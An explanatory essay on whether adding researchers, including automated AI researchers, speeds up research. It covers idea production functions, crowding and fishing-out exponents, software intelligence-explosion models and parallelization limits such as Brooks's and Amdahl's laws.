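# Do More Researchers Make Research Go Faster?

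## What it means for research to go faster

The rate of scientific and engineering progress depends on how many people work on it, but doubling the number of people seldom doubles the rate. Economists have studied this relationship since the 1990s as part of the theory of long-run growth, and managers of large projects encounter it whenever they add staff to a late project. People who study AI have recently begun studying it too, because AI systems may soon supply more research labour than all the researchers any university system could train.

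Suppose a laboratory with a steady staff will need ten years, at its present pace, to develop a battery that holds twice the charge. Tomorrow it gets ten times as many researchers. The battery will take one year if ten times the people do ten times the useful work, and still take ten if the newcomers add nothing. Most serious estimates fall somewhere between, and they differ from one another by years.

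### Why two laboratories are not like two factories

Ten times the people and machines would produce ordinary goods about ten times as fast. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) gives the economist's usual argument that adding an identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers, should double output. The second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the first one's blueprint, because any number of people can use an idea at the same time. Jones therefore calls ideas "infinitely usable".

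The same property makes the argument fail when the product is the idea itself. If a second team finds the electrolyte that the first team has just found, the world still has only one new electrolyte, though the repetition has some value as a check. So, the economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that people can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. How far this is possible varies by problem and isn't guaranteed in advance.

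### The idea production function

Growth economists put the relation into a single formula, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the productivity of a whole economy or the number of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is the proportional improvement per year, so 2 percent is the same speed whether the starting point is primitive or advanced. S is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers. The constant α sets the units and includes the effect of anything else that changes research productivity.

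The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much a larger S speeds up research at a given moment. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and when it is below 1, the speed rises by less. The exponent β, called the fishing-out parameter, determines how quickly each further proportional improvement gets harder as A rises. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the traditional nicknames "stepping on toes" for the first effect and "fishing out" for the second. Both happen on a crowded lake, where boats get in one another's way and each fish caught leaves fewer to catch later.

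Having ten times as many researchers would multiply the laboratory's research speed by 10^λ and divide the ten-year wait by the same factor.

| λ | Speed with 10 times the researchers | The ten-year result arrives after | Speed with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1 year | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | about 1 year 9 months | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | about 4 years | 6.3 times |

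Nobody knows which row is right. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compiled the records of researcher numbers and progress that most later work relies on. They take λ = 1 as their base case, repeat their main calculations at 0.75, and note that economists have reached no consensus on the value. They also suspect that it depends on the pace of hiring. A laboratory that doubles its staff within a year will duplicate more work, and have to hire less talented people, than one that doubles over a generation. λ may therefore be lower in the example above, where the tenfold increase comes overnight.

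λ can also be above 1 if researchers make one another more productive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40, with β = 1.01. Taken literally, this would mean that ten times as many researchers make research go 25 times as fast. That is hard to accept because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers over the period studied. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the gains attributed to research effort may have come from more chips.

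### Crowding now, harder ideas later

λ and β can both make research progress slower than one might hope, but in different ways. λ describes how much more a large research force gets done than a small one at a given moment. β describes how progress slows over time, which would happen even in a laboratory whose staff never changed and never got in each other's way.

β therefore does not affect the answer to the battery question. The enlarged laboratory has to solve the same problems as the small one, from the easy ones at the start to the hard ones at the end, and it solves each of them 10^λ times as fast. β determines how much farther the larger laboratory gets in a given time.

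With S constant, the formula implies that A^β rises in a straight line, at the rate αβS^λ per year. Doubling S immediately multiplies both the speed of progress and the slope of that line by 2^λ. In the long run, A^β is 2^λ times as large as it would have been, so A is only 2^(λ/β) times as large. If λ = 1 and β = 3, the speed doubles immediately, but the level of technology is eventually only 1.26 times what it would otherwise have been.

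Suppose that, under those values, technology starts out improving by 1 percent a year. After a century, the original research force has raised it to 1.59 times its starting level. A force twice the size, which starts at 2 percent a year, has raised it to 1.91 times, a level the original force would need two hundred years to reach. The ratio between the two levels is 1.21 and slowly approaching 1.26, and the growth rates have fallen to 0.25 and 0.29 percent a year. The doubled force therefore reaches every level of technology in half the time, but after a century its level and growth rate are only modestly higher. People who disagree about whether more researchers "work" are sometimes just comparing different quantities.

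Charles Jones finds that a β of 3 is roughly consistent with the record of the whole United States economy, if λ is 1. For the density of transistors on chips, he gets about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would eventually multiply density by 2^5, or 32. The two figures are closer than they look because β depends on how progress is measured, and a 32-fold gain in transistor density is worth far less than a 32-fold gain in economic output. The time needed to reach a given result does not depend on the units used for progress, which is one reason to prefer it when asking whether research went faster.

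*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses both exponents, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, to calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. On the ordinary path, the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent. To go ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because crowding reduces the speedup to 21.5 to the power 0.75, or about 10. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must keep growing by 40 percent a year just to hold the pace. By the end of the decade, effort has increased more than 600-fold. The increase is so much larger than tenfold partly because the number of researchers grows over the ordinary century too, and that growth also has to fit into the decade.

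### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

So far S has been the number of researchers. A laboratory could also get researchers who work faster or who are more able, and neither is the same as getting more researchers.

Making researchers faster avoids the crowding penalty that comes with adding more of them. A researcher who works ten times as fast does ten years of work in one, with each step still building on the one before and no colleague duplicating the work in the meantime. If thinking were the only thing that took time, a tenfold increase in researchers' speed would make progress ten times as fast whatever the value of λ, while a tenfold increase in their number would make it 5.6 times as fast at λ = 0.75.

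Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, separate these quantities by imagining three AI companies with the same total computing power. The ordinary one has about 4,000 staff. The slow one has 800, who get a fiftieth of the time and are no better than today's median researcher. The automated one has 50 times as many staff as the ordinary company, each with 50 times as much time and as good as the best people in the field. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the ordinary company progresses at least ten times as fast as the slow one, and they argue that anyone who agrees should expect a similar jump, perhaps twentyfold, from the ordinary company to the automated one. They allow for severe crowding as staff numbers grow. The exponent they apply to the number of people is 0.7 from 800 to 4,000 but only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000, so the latter fifty-fold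 increase is worth a factor of about 3.

These are guesses, as their authors say, and no one has run the experiment. Tripling the number of researchers and making each 50 times faster would speed up research by a factor of 150 if thinking were all that mattered, before any allowance for quality. Anyone who guesses 20 is already assuming that research is held back a good deal by the things that stayed the same, above all the computing power for experiments.

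Researcher quality is harder to put into the formula. Bloom and colleagues handle it by measuring S as research spending divided by the wage of educated workers, so that a less able researcher, who presumably earns less, counts for less than one. This works for small differences in ability but may fail for large ones because, as Chan and colleagues remark, even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Improvements in the quality of human researchers have also been a poor source of lasting growth. Charles Jones observes that if each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of schooling raise the level of productivity once, and the next generation has to start its schooling from the beginning.

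AI systems are different here, because both their number and their quality can keep rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two separately. Gains in efficiency let the same chips run more automated researchers, which are AI systems that do a human researcher's work and can run in many copies. These gains therefore act like population growth. Gains in capability widen the range of research tasks that AI can do, but add no labour by themselves.

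### When the other inputs stay the same

Researchers need instruments, materials, computing power and time to use them. How much ten times as many researchers can achieve depends on whether these resources also grow and, if they do not, on how well thinking can substitute for them.

Greenblatt and Lifland use the example of growing wheat, which takes land and water. With a hundredth of the water the harvest collapses, but a hundred times the water on the same land helps little. Land and water are complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is plenty of the other. Well water and river water are substitutes, since a farmer who runs short of one can pump the other. Most pairs of inputs lie between these extremes. Economists measure where a pair lies by its elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which users shift the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes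 by 1 percent. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

Economists commonly combine two inputs with a formula that holds σ, the elasticity of substitution, constant. If thinking and experiments count equally in a research project, and thinking increases tenfold while experiments stay the same, output rises 4.3-fold at σ = 2, 3.2-fold at σ = 1 and 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5. More thinking can raise output without limit in the first two cases, but at σ = 0.5 even unlimited thinking could not more than double it. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an everyday example of the last case, which is that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

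Low substitutability between researchers and equipment can look like crowding. A laboratory with ten times the staff and no new instruments might go only twice as fast, and someone who counted only staff would report a λ of 0.3, even if no two people had ever done the same work. The spending measure that Bloom and colleagues use includes equipment, so it describes research in which staff and equipment grow together. Adding many AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips increases only one input, so Chan and colleagues expect lower returns in that case.

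### Why the question has become pressing

For most of history, the number of researchers changed so slowly that these questions were not urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the human research force grows by at most 4 percent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grew about 25-fold a year in the mid-2020s, roughly 600 times faster.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce could get. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, every day. An AI system uses roughly half a million tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems of expert ability will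 cost no more to run than present ones. It doesn't cover how much faster 20 million researchers would go than a few thousand, which depends on λ and σ. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development that AI completes under only high-level supervision had already risen from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

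AI research is also unusual because it can produce more researchers. If every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, S grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate in the formula becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. A small error in either exponent hardly matters over a decade of ordinary hiring, but here it can change whether the formula predicts that progress will speed up or slow down.

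Writers on the subject take four main positions. Some, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, hold that skilled researchers have always been the scarce input, so a vast new supply would speed research up enormously. Trammell argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once with the tools available, because some steps must wait for others and someone has to fit the pieces together. A third view is that experiments and other slow steps set the pace, however much thinking researchers do. Benjamin Jones turns this view into a model of research tasks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Others expect extra researchers to add little because talent is rare and attention is limited, so most newcomers are less able than existing researchers and much of what they find goes unread.

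## The case that researchers are the scarce input

Almost all economists would accept that, other things being equal, more people looking for ideas will find more of them. Those who regard researchers as the scarce input also think that the effect is large, and that progress has been slow mainly because people take decades to raise and train. Three papers from the 1990s supply the theory behind this view, and the recent forecasts about AI use the same equations with new numbers.

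### Romer, Kremer and Jones

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treated invention as the work of paid researchers, whereas in earlier growth models, technology improved by itself. In Romer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research. In the idea production function, this means λ is 1 and β is 0. Proportional improvements get no harder to find as technology advances, because existing knowledge makes each researcher more productive. A country that doubled its research staff and kept it at the new size would permanently double its growth rate.

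Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) applied a similar assumption to the whole of human history. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the invention, so a larger population invents faster. Until recently, better technology mostly meant more food, and more food meant more people. If both links hold, population should grow faster the larger it gets, and Kremer found that it did from prehistory until about the 1960s. Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When contact resumed after 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is also their order by size, as Kremer's model predicts, though four regions that differ in many other ways are weak evidence.

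Charles Jones then showed that Romer's version could not be right. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not risen at all. Jones kept the general form of the equation but made β positive and let λ fall below 1. Steady growth then requires a growing research force:

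long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, so a single round of hiring has no lasting effect on the growth rate.

On this view, unlike in Romer's model, one round of hiring can't raise growth permanently. But researchers become more important in another way, because growth fades out if their number stops rising. Human populations are growing more slowly, and a country can't keep moving a larger share of its workers into research forever. Kremer's loop, in which new ideas supported more people, who then produced more ideas, broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore this loop, because developers can turn better technology directly into more researchers.

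### When research produces researchers

The algebra is short. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives the absolute rate of progress:

dA/dt = α S^λ A^(1−β)

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A be the efficiency of that software and C the computing power that runs the automated researchers. The research force grows in proportion to both, so S = CA in suitable units, and

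dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

where δ is a constant like α. Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C held constant, each doubling of A multiplies this by 2^(λ−β), which is why progress accelerates only when λ is greater than β. At λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before. At λ = 0.75 and β = 1, each takes 19 percent longer.

Because the doubling times shrink, infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Using the high exponents they derive from AI research and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues find that the pace of progress would be ten times today's after about a year and a half. On the same figures, A would reach infinity less than two months later. They agree that this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. The equation is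 therefore useful, if at all, for the early part of the curve.

A loop too weak to accelerate by itself may still matter a great deal if computing power keeps growing. When λ is below β, the growth rate of A settles at λ/(β−λ) times the growth rate of C. At λ = 0.75 and β = 1, software would improve at three times the growth rate of computing power. If the efficiency gains were not used to run more researchers, software would improve at only three quarters of the growth rate of computing power, so the loop makes software progress four times as fast without any explosion.

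Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a version of the loop with simple numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If instead they take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and a little over 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

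Eth and Davidson express this as a number, r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. It corresponds to λ/β, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Their best guess from past data is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth. The lower range includes 1, so it supports little more than their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely".

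They also expect a burst of progress even if r is below 1, because the first jump in the number of researchers is so large. Suppose the jump cuts software's doubling time from about six months to one month. With r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r = 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days. The jump could be smaller at first than the number of AI copies suggests. If an early system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

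Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add experiments to the equation. Research input becomes a mixture of thinking and computing power for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and only the thinking grows. The condition for acceleration is therefore stricter, because λ multiplied by the weight of thinking in the mixture must now exceed β. They start from AI that can replace every employee with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that this would make software progress about eight times as fast at first, and they put the median r at 1.2. In their simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year with a probability of about 60 percent, and more than ten years with a probability of about 20 percent. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith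 in the exact figures.

### Loops that run through the whole economy

Automated researchers could design better chips as well as better software, and better chips would run more researchers. In the simplest case, with both software and hardware research fully automated, the two values of r add up. A software loop with r = 0.6 would slow down on its own, and so would a hardware loop with r = 0.5, but together they have an r of 1.1, so progress would accelerate. This leaves out the years it takes to build a chip factory.

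*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model with several research sectors, where ideas and automation in each can make the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation everywhere else, leads within six years to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the equations.

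The 5 percent figure is striking because the rest of research could stay almost entirely human. However, the result assumes that software research is completely automated and that the trends used to calibrate the model continue far outside the observed range. Davidson and colleagues consider bottleneck tasks and find that the result still holds if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The disagreement is then about the speed of automation, and Chan and colleagues note that no data show which tasks will be hardest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise leaves to future research an empirical estimate of the acceleration condition that includes economic loops.

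Forethought's earlier *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gave rough odds that three of the loops would sustain acceleration: about 50 percent for the software loop alone, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for the production of more chips. Because the slower loops have better odds, someone who doubts a sudden software explosion may still expect a long acceleration through hardware.

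All these models assume that S = CA is a fair description of a research force, and this is their easiest assumption to challenge. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Trammell doubts that λ would stay constant as the number of researchers multiplied, and Ord doubts that the loop could run as quickly as the equation implies.

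### Three centuries in a decade

For technology as a whole, a loop of this kind would die out. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which give an r of only about 0.3. Their argument does not depend on the loop, because they take the growth in AI labour as given, from trends in chips and algorithms, and calculate its effect on everything else.

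MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. By then, a shortage of electric power has stopped training runs from getting larger, and there is no software loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run AI doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, a rise that would take more than 300 years at the usual 1.25 percent a year. Solving the equation exactly from a starting rate of 1.25 percent gives a slightly lower figure, about 33-fold or 280 years, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

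With λ at 0.75, crowding reduces the gain from ten million times the effort to about 175,000 times the speed on problems of the same difficulty. The problems also get harder so quickly that, by the end of the decade, technology is advancing only about 40 times as fast as today. That is still far more than the scenario needs, because a century of progress in a decade requires roughly a 600-fold increase in effort, and the assumed increase is more than ten thousand times larger.

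The margin shrinks if λ falls as researchers become more numerous. In a footnote that credits Trammell with the point, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace the power of S with its logarithm, chosen so that a small increase in researchers has the same effect as before. They also remove the fishing-out effect. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises annual growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent, which is only 13 times as fast. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear when the fishing-out effect is restored. Both curves fit the historical record because the number of researchers has never grown a million-fold.

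A λ of 0.75 may also be too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent crowding effect to a fall in researchers' average ability. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so a growing profession recruits less able people. Copies of an AI system would not get worse as their number rose, so their λ might be closer to 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two replies to the objection that research also needs laboratories. The first is that progress need not be spread evenly across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply most of a century's worth even if particle physics made none. The second is that where experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the right ones and analysing the results. The first reply is weaker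 than it looks, because 300 years of advances in mathematics and software would be worth less to most people than 300 years of advances in everything.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

The calculations so far depend on exponents that people can dispute indefinitely. Greenblatt and Lifland try to avoid this dispute with their three imaginary companies, SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. The companies share a computing budget equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips running for a year.

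| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median | a normal mix | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's staff think fifty times as fast, so its fifty years pass within one calendar year. The chip counts differ only to keep total compute constant, and Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage from running a single computation for decades.

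They chose the numbers so that, after allowing for crowding, the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would roughly match the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly crippled, but doubts that AutomatedCorp would be much faster than NormalCorp, must therefore explain why returns to labour happen to run out at the present human level. To show how odd that would be, they imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers match our median. An ordinary human laboratory would seem as implausibly fast to the aliens as AutomatedCorp does to us. Alien sceptics could argue, as ours do, that extra thinking would add little, but they would be wrong.

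One commenter on the post thinks a tenfold speedup for AutomatedCorp is more likely than the guess of 20, because a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights fifty times over. The reply was that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage is in serial speed. Even at an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest penalty the post's author had come across, fifty times as many workers would be worth about five times the speed. Each worker would also be better at the job and fifty times as fast.

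A more damaging reply is that nobody knows how to do AI research with 625,000 chips for every researcher, as SlowCorp must. Current methods suit the current ratio of labour to computing power, and ordinary training runs take longer than the week SlowCorp has. If the field had developed with so many chips and so few people, it would have shortened its training runs and automated most of its routine tests long ago. Much of SlowCorp's handicap may therefore come from the sudden change. If so, the handicap is a poor guide to how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

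Greenblatt and Lifland note that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the dozen years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system of 2012, so no single ratio can be essential. The commenter replies that this growth was gradual and the field had time to adapt. But AutomatedCorp would also have time, because its staff get fifty years of work in each calendar year and could spend some of it redesigning their methods around scarce chips, as the commenter concedes. The commenter's reply therefore doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would be slow, but it does remove much of the support for the guess of 20, because the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that has had decades to adapt, and nobody has much intuition about how it would do.

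### The compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the argument to biology in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei's central prediction is that they would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100 (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

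A small number of people, often the same ones, have made a large share of the important advances in biological tools, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Many advances could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general tool for editing genes for another 25 years. If such delays happened because nobody able to see the possibility was working on the problem, a large supply of able researchers should remove many of them.

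Amodei concedes that much else limits the speed of research. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some questions can't be answered by thought alone because the data is missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Clinical trials and the law add delays, though Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments need some minimum number of rounds and each round takes time.

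The forecast is therefore that a workforce of millions, each thinking at least ten times as fast as a human, would speed up biology research tenfold. If research required only thinking, their speed alone would account for the whole gain. So in Amodei's account, researchers are the scarce input in biology today, but would no longer be well before the speedup reached a hundredfold.

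## The case that only so many researchers can work at once

Amodei's millions of AI biologists could speed up research tenfold only if they all had something useful to do at the same time. In the idea production function, they always do. Some of their effort is wasted if λ is below 1, but enough researchers can still bring research to any speed. Sceptics disagree. For instance, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many AI agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Crowding has several causes, which take effect at different numbers of researchers and have different remedies.

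### Duplicated work

Suppose a field has m projects worth doing, and n researchers each pick one at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that one researcher passes over a given project is 1 − 1/m, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − 1/m)^n. On average, the number of different projects they cover is

m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

With 100 projects, 10 researchers cover 9.6, 100 cover 63, and 1,000 cover nearly all. Going from 10 to 100 researchers multiplies the useful work by 6.6, for a λ of 0.82. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.6, for a λ of 0.2. So λ falls as more researchers join the field.

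Real researchers reduce duplication by talking to one another, but they also increase it by favouring the same fashionable problems. If half of the 100 researchers choose among the ten most popular projects and the rest among the other 90, they cover only about 48 of the 100 projects. AI researchers could duplicate more work, because copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr may have got further with quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have in the same time.

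Duplication wastes less effort when projects often fail, because a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If each attempt has an even chance of success, 100 researchers with one project each will complete 50 on average, while 100 who choose among those projects at random will complete 39. Random choice then loses 21 percent of the possible results, compared with 37 percent when every attempt succeeds.

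### The best of many attempts

In some research only the best result counts, as when chemists test a thousand compounds to find one drug. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models technology in general this way. In the model, researchers draw possible techniques at random, and a new one matters only if it beats the best so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) shows that after K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in K, whatever distribution the draws come from, though the distribution does affect how large the improvements are.

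If luck is thin-tailed, like human height, extreme results are very rare and the best of n draws grows only with the logarithm of n. If luck is fat-tailed, like the sizes of cities, the best draw grows as a power of n. In a thin-tailed (exponential) case where the average draw is worth 1, the best of 10 draws is worth 2.9 on average, the best of 100 is worth 5.2 and the best of 1,000 is worth 7.5. In a fat-tailed case where the power is one half, each tenfold increase in draws multiplies the best result by about 3.2.

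Kortum chose fat tails to fit the American data. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the model, starts from the fact that industry employed more and more researchers while the yearly number of domestic patents had barely changed since the 1920s. Productivity still kept rising. A constant flow of patents can produce steady percentage growth only if the average patent keeps raising productivity by the same percentage, which requires a fat tail. Jones instead points to the large increase in patents and academic papers, which fits thin tails, where each new idea is a smaller improvement.

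Kortum's search does not by itself limit how many people can take part. A thousand researchers who each make one draw a day make as many draws in a day as one researcher makes in a thousand days. In the idea production function, λ is therefore 1, and β captures the growing rarity of records. Crowding appears when a discovery changes where it makes sense to look next, which Kortum left out for simplicity. Suppose every round of a thin-tailed search starts from the best result of the previous round. A goal 30 units away then takes one researcher 30 rounds, ten researchers about 10, a hundred about 6, and a thousand about 4. One researcher working a thousand times as fast would finish all 30 rounds in 3 percent of the time one round takes now.

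### Communication and training

Frederick Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s when he wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. People who work on connected parts have to keep one another informed, and newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it.

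A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If keeping up with each colleague takes half a percent of a person's working time, ten people do the work of about 9.5, fifty do the work of 38, and a hundred do the work of 50. Past that point, each newcomer takes up more of their colleagues' working time than they add, so 150 people get hardly more done than 50.

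Large organisations avoid this problem by limiting who has to talk to whom. If the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and one member of each team talks to the other teams, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. This works only if each team can do its part without knowing much about the rest.

Whether adding people speeds up a project depends on how much work is left. Suppose ten people have 12 days of work left when their manager adds ten newcomers. For the first ten days, the newcomers produce nothing, and training them takes half of everyone else's time. The project then takes 13.5 days instead of 12. If the original team had 100 days of work left, the same hiring would cut the time to 57.5 days. In this example, hiring saves time only if more than 15 days of work remain, so Brooks's law applies to late hiring, and it can still be worth building a large team early.

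### Steps that have to wait

When a step needs the result of an earlier one, it has to wait, however well the researchers communicate. This is a serial dependency, and the longest chain of such steps is the project's critical path. Suppose a project has 1,000 researcher-days of work and a critical path of 100 days. Ten people need at least 100 days, because of both the amount of work and the length of the chain.

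The ten researchers need at most 190 days, provided that nobody stands idle while a task is ready to start. On any day when someone has nothing to do, the others must be working on every task that can start, so the longest remaining chain gets one day shorter. That can happen on at most 100 days. Those days use up at least 100 researcher-days, leaving at most 900, which is enough to keep all ten people busy for 90 days.

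| Researchers | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days |
| 10 | 100 to 190 days |
| 100 | 100 to 109 days |
| 1,000 | 100 to 101 days |
| 10, each ten times as fast | 10 to 19 days |
| 1, a hundred times as fast | 10 days |

The last two rows contain as much labour as the row with 100 ordinary researchers, but they take a fifth of the time or less. This is because faster researchers shorten every step in the chain, whereas adding people doesn't shorten any. The comparison assumes that all the steps consist of thinking. If 40 of the 100 days are spent waiting for cells to grow, even the fastest researcher will need at least 40 days.

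The example also shows how wrong a prediction based on λ can be. Someone who had seen only the change from one researcher to ten would estimate λ at between 0.72 and 1, and would predict that 1,000 people work at least 145 times as fast as one, when in fact they work 10 times as fast.

Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. Making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65 percent, and even infinite speed on that part would speed it up by about 67 percent. Duraisamy admits that the calculation is simplistic, since the proportions may change along the way.

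In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that certain problems in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation are inherently serial, because each step needs the result of the last. Other work is serial only because of the method used. Developers used to train language models that read a text one word after another. They then switched to transformers, which process all the words of a training passage at once, and this removed a long chain of steps from every training run.

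### Trammell's ceiling

A constant λ cannot describe a project that takes at least 100 days however many people join it. Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology to the model: the tools and methods that let people divide research, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Effective research is the lesser of the research input S and the amount P that these tools can absorb. In the idea production function, this means

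growth rate of A = α [min(S, P)]^λ A^(−β)

While S is below P, the usual equation holds exactly. Once S exceeds P, more researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the whole factory faster. The limit on how fast engineers can improve the factory therefore depends on the tools available at the time, and later tools can raise it.

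AI research has a ceiling for similar reasons. More chips allow more training runs at once, but each run contains a long chain of computations that must be done in order, and only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten the time this takes. Researchers also can't try everything at once. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. A million AI researchers therefore have to choose promising directions, divide them up, and learn from one another's results.

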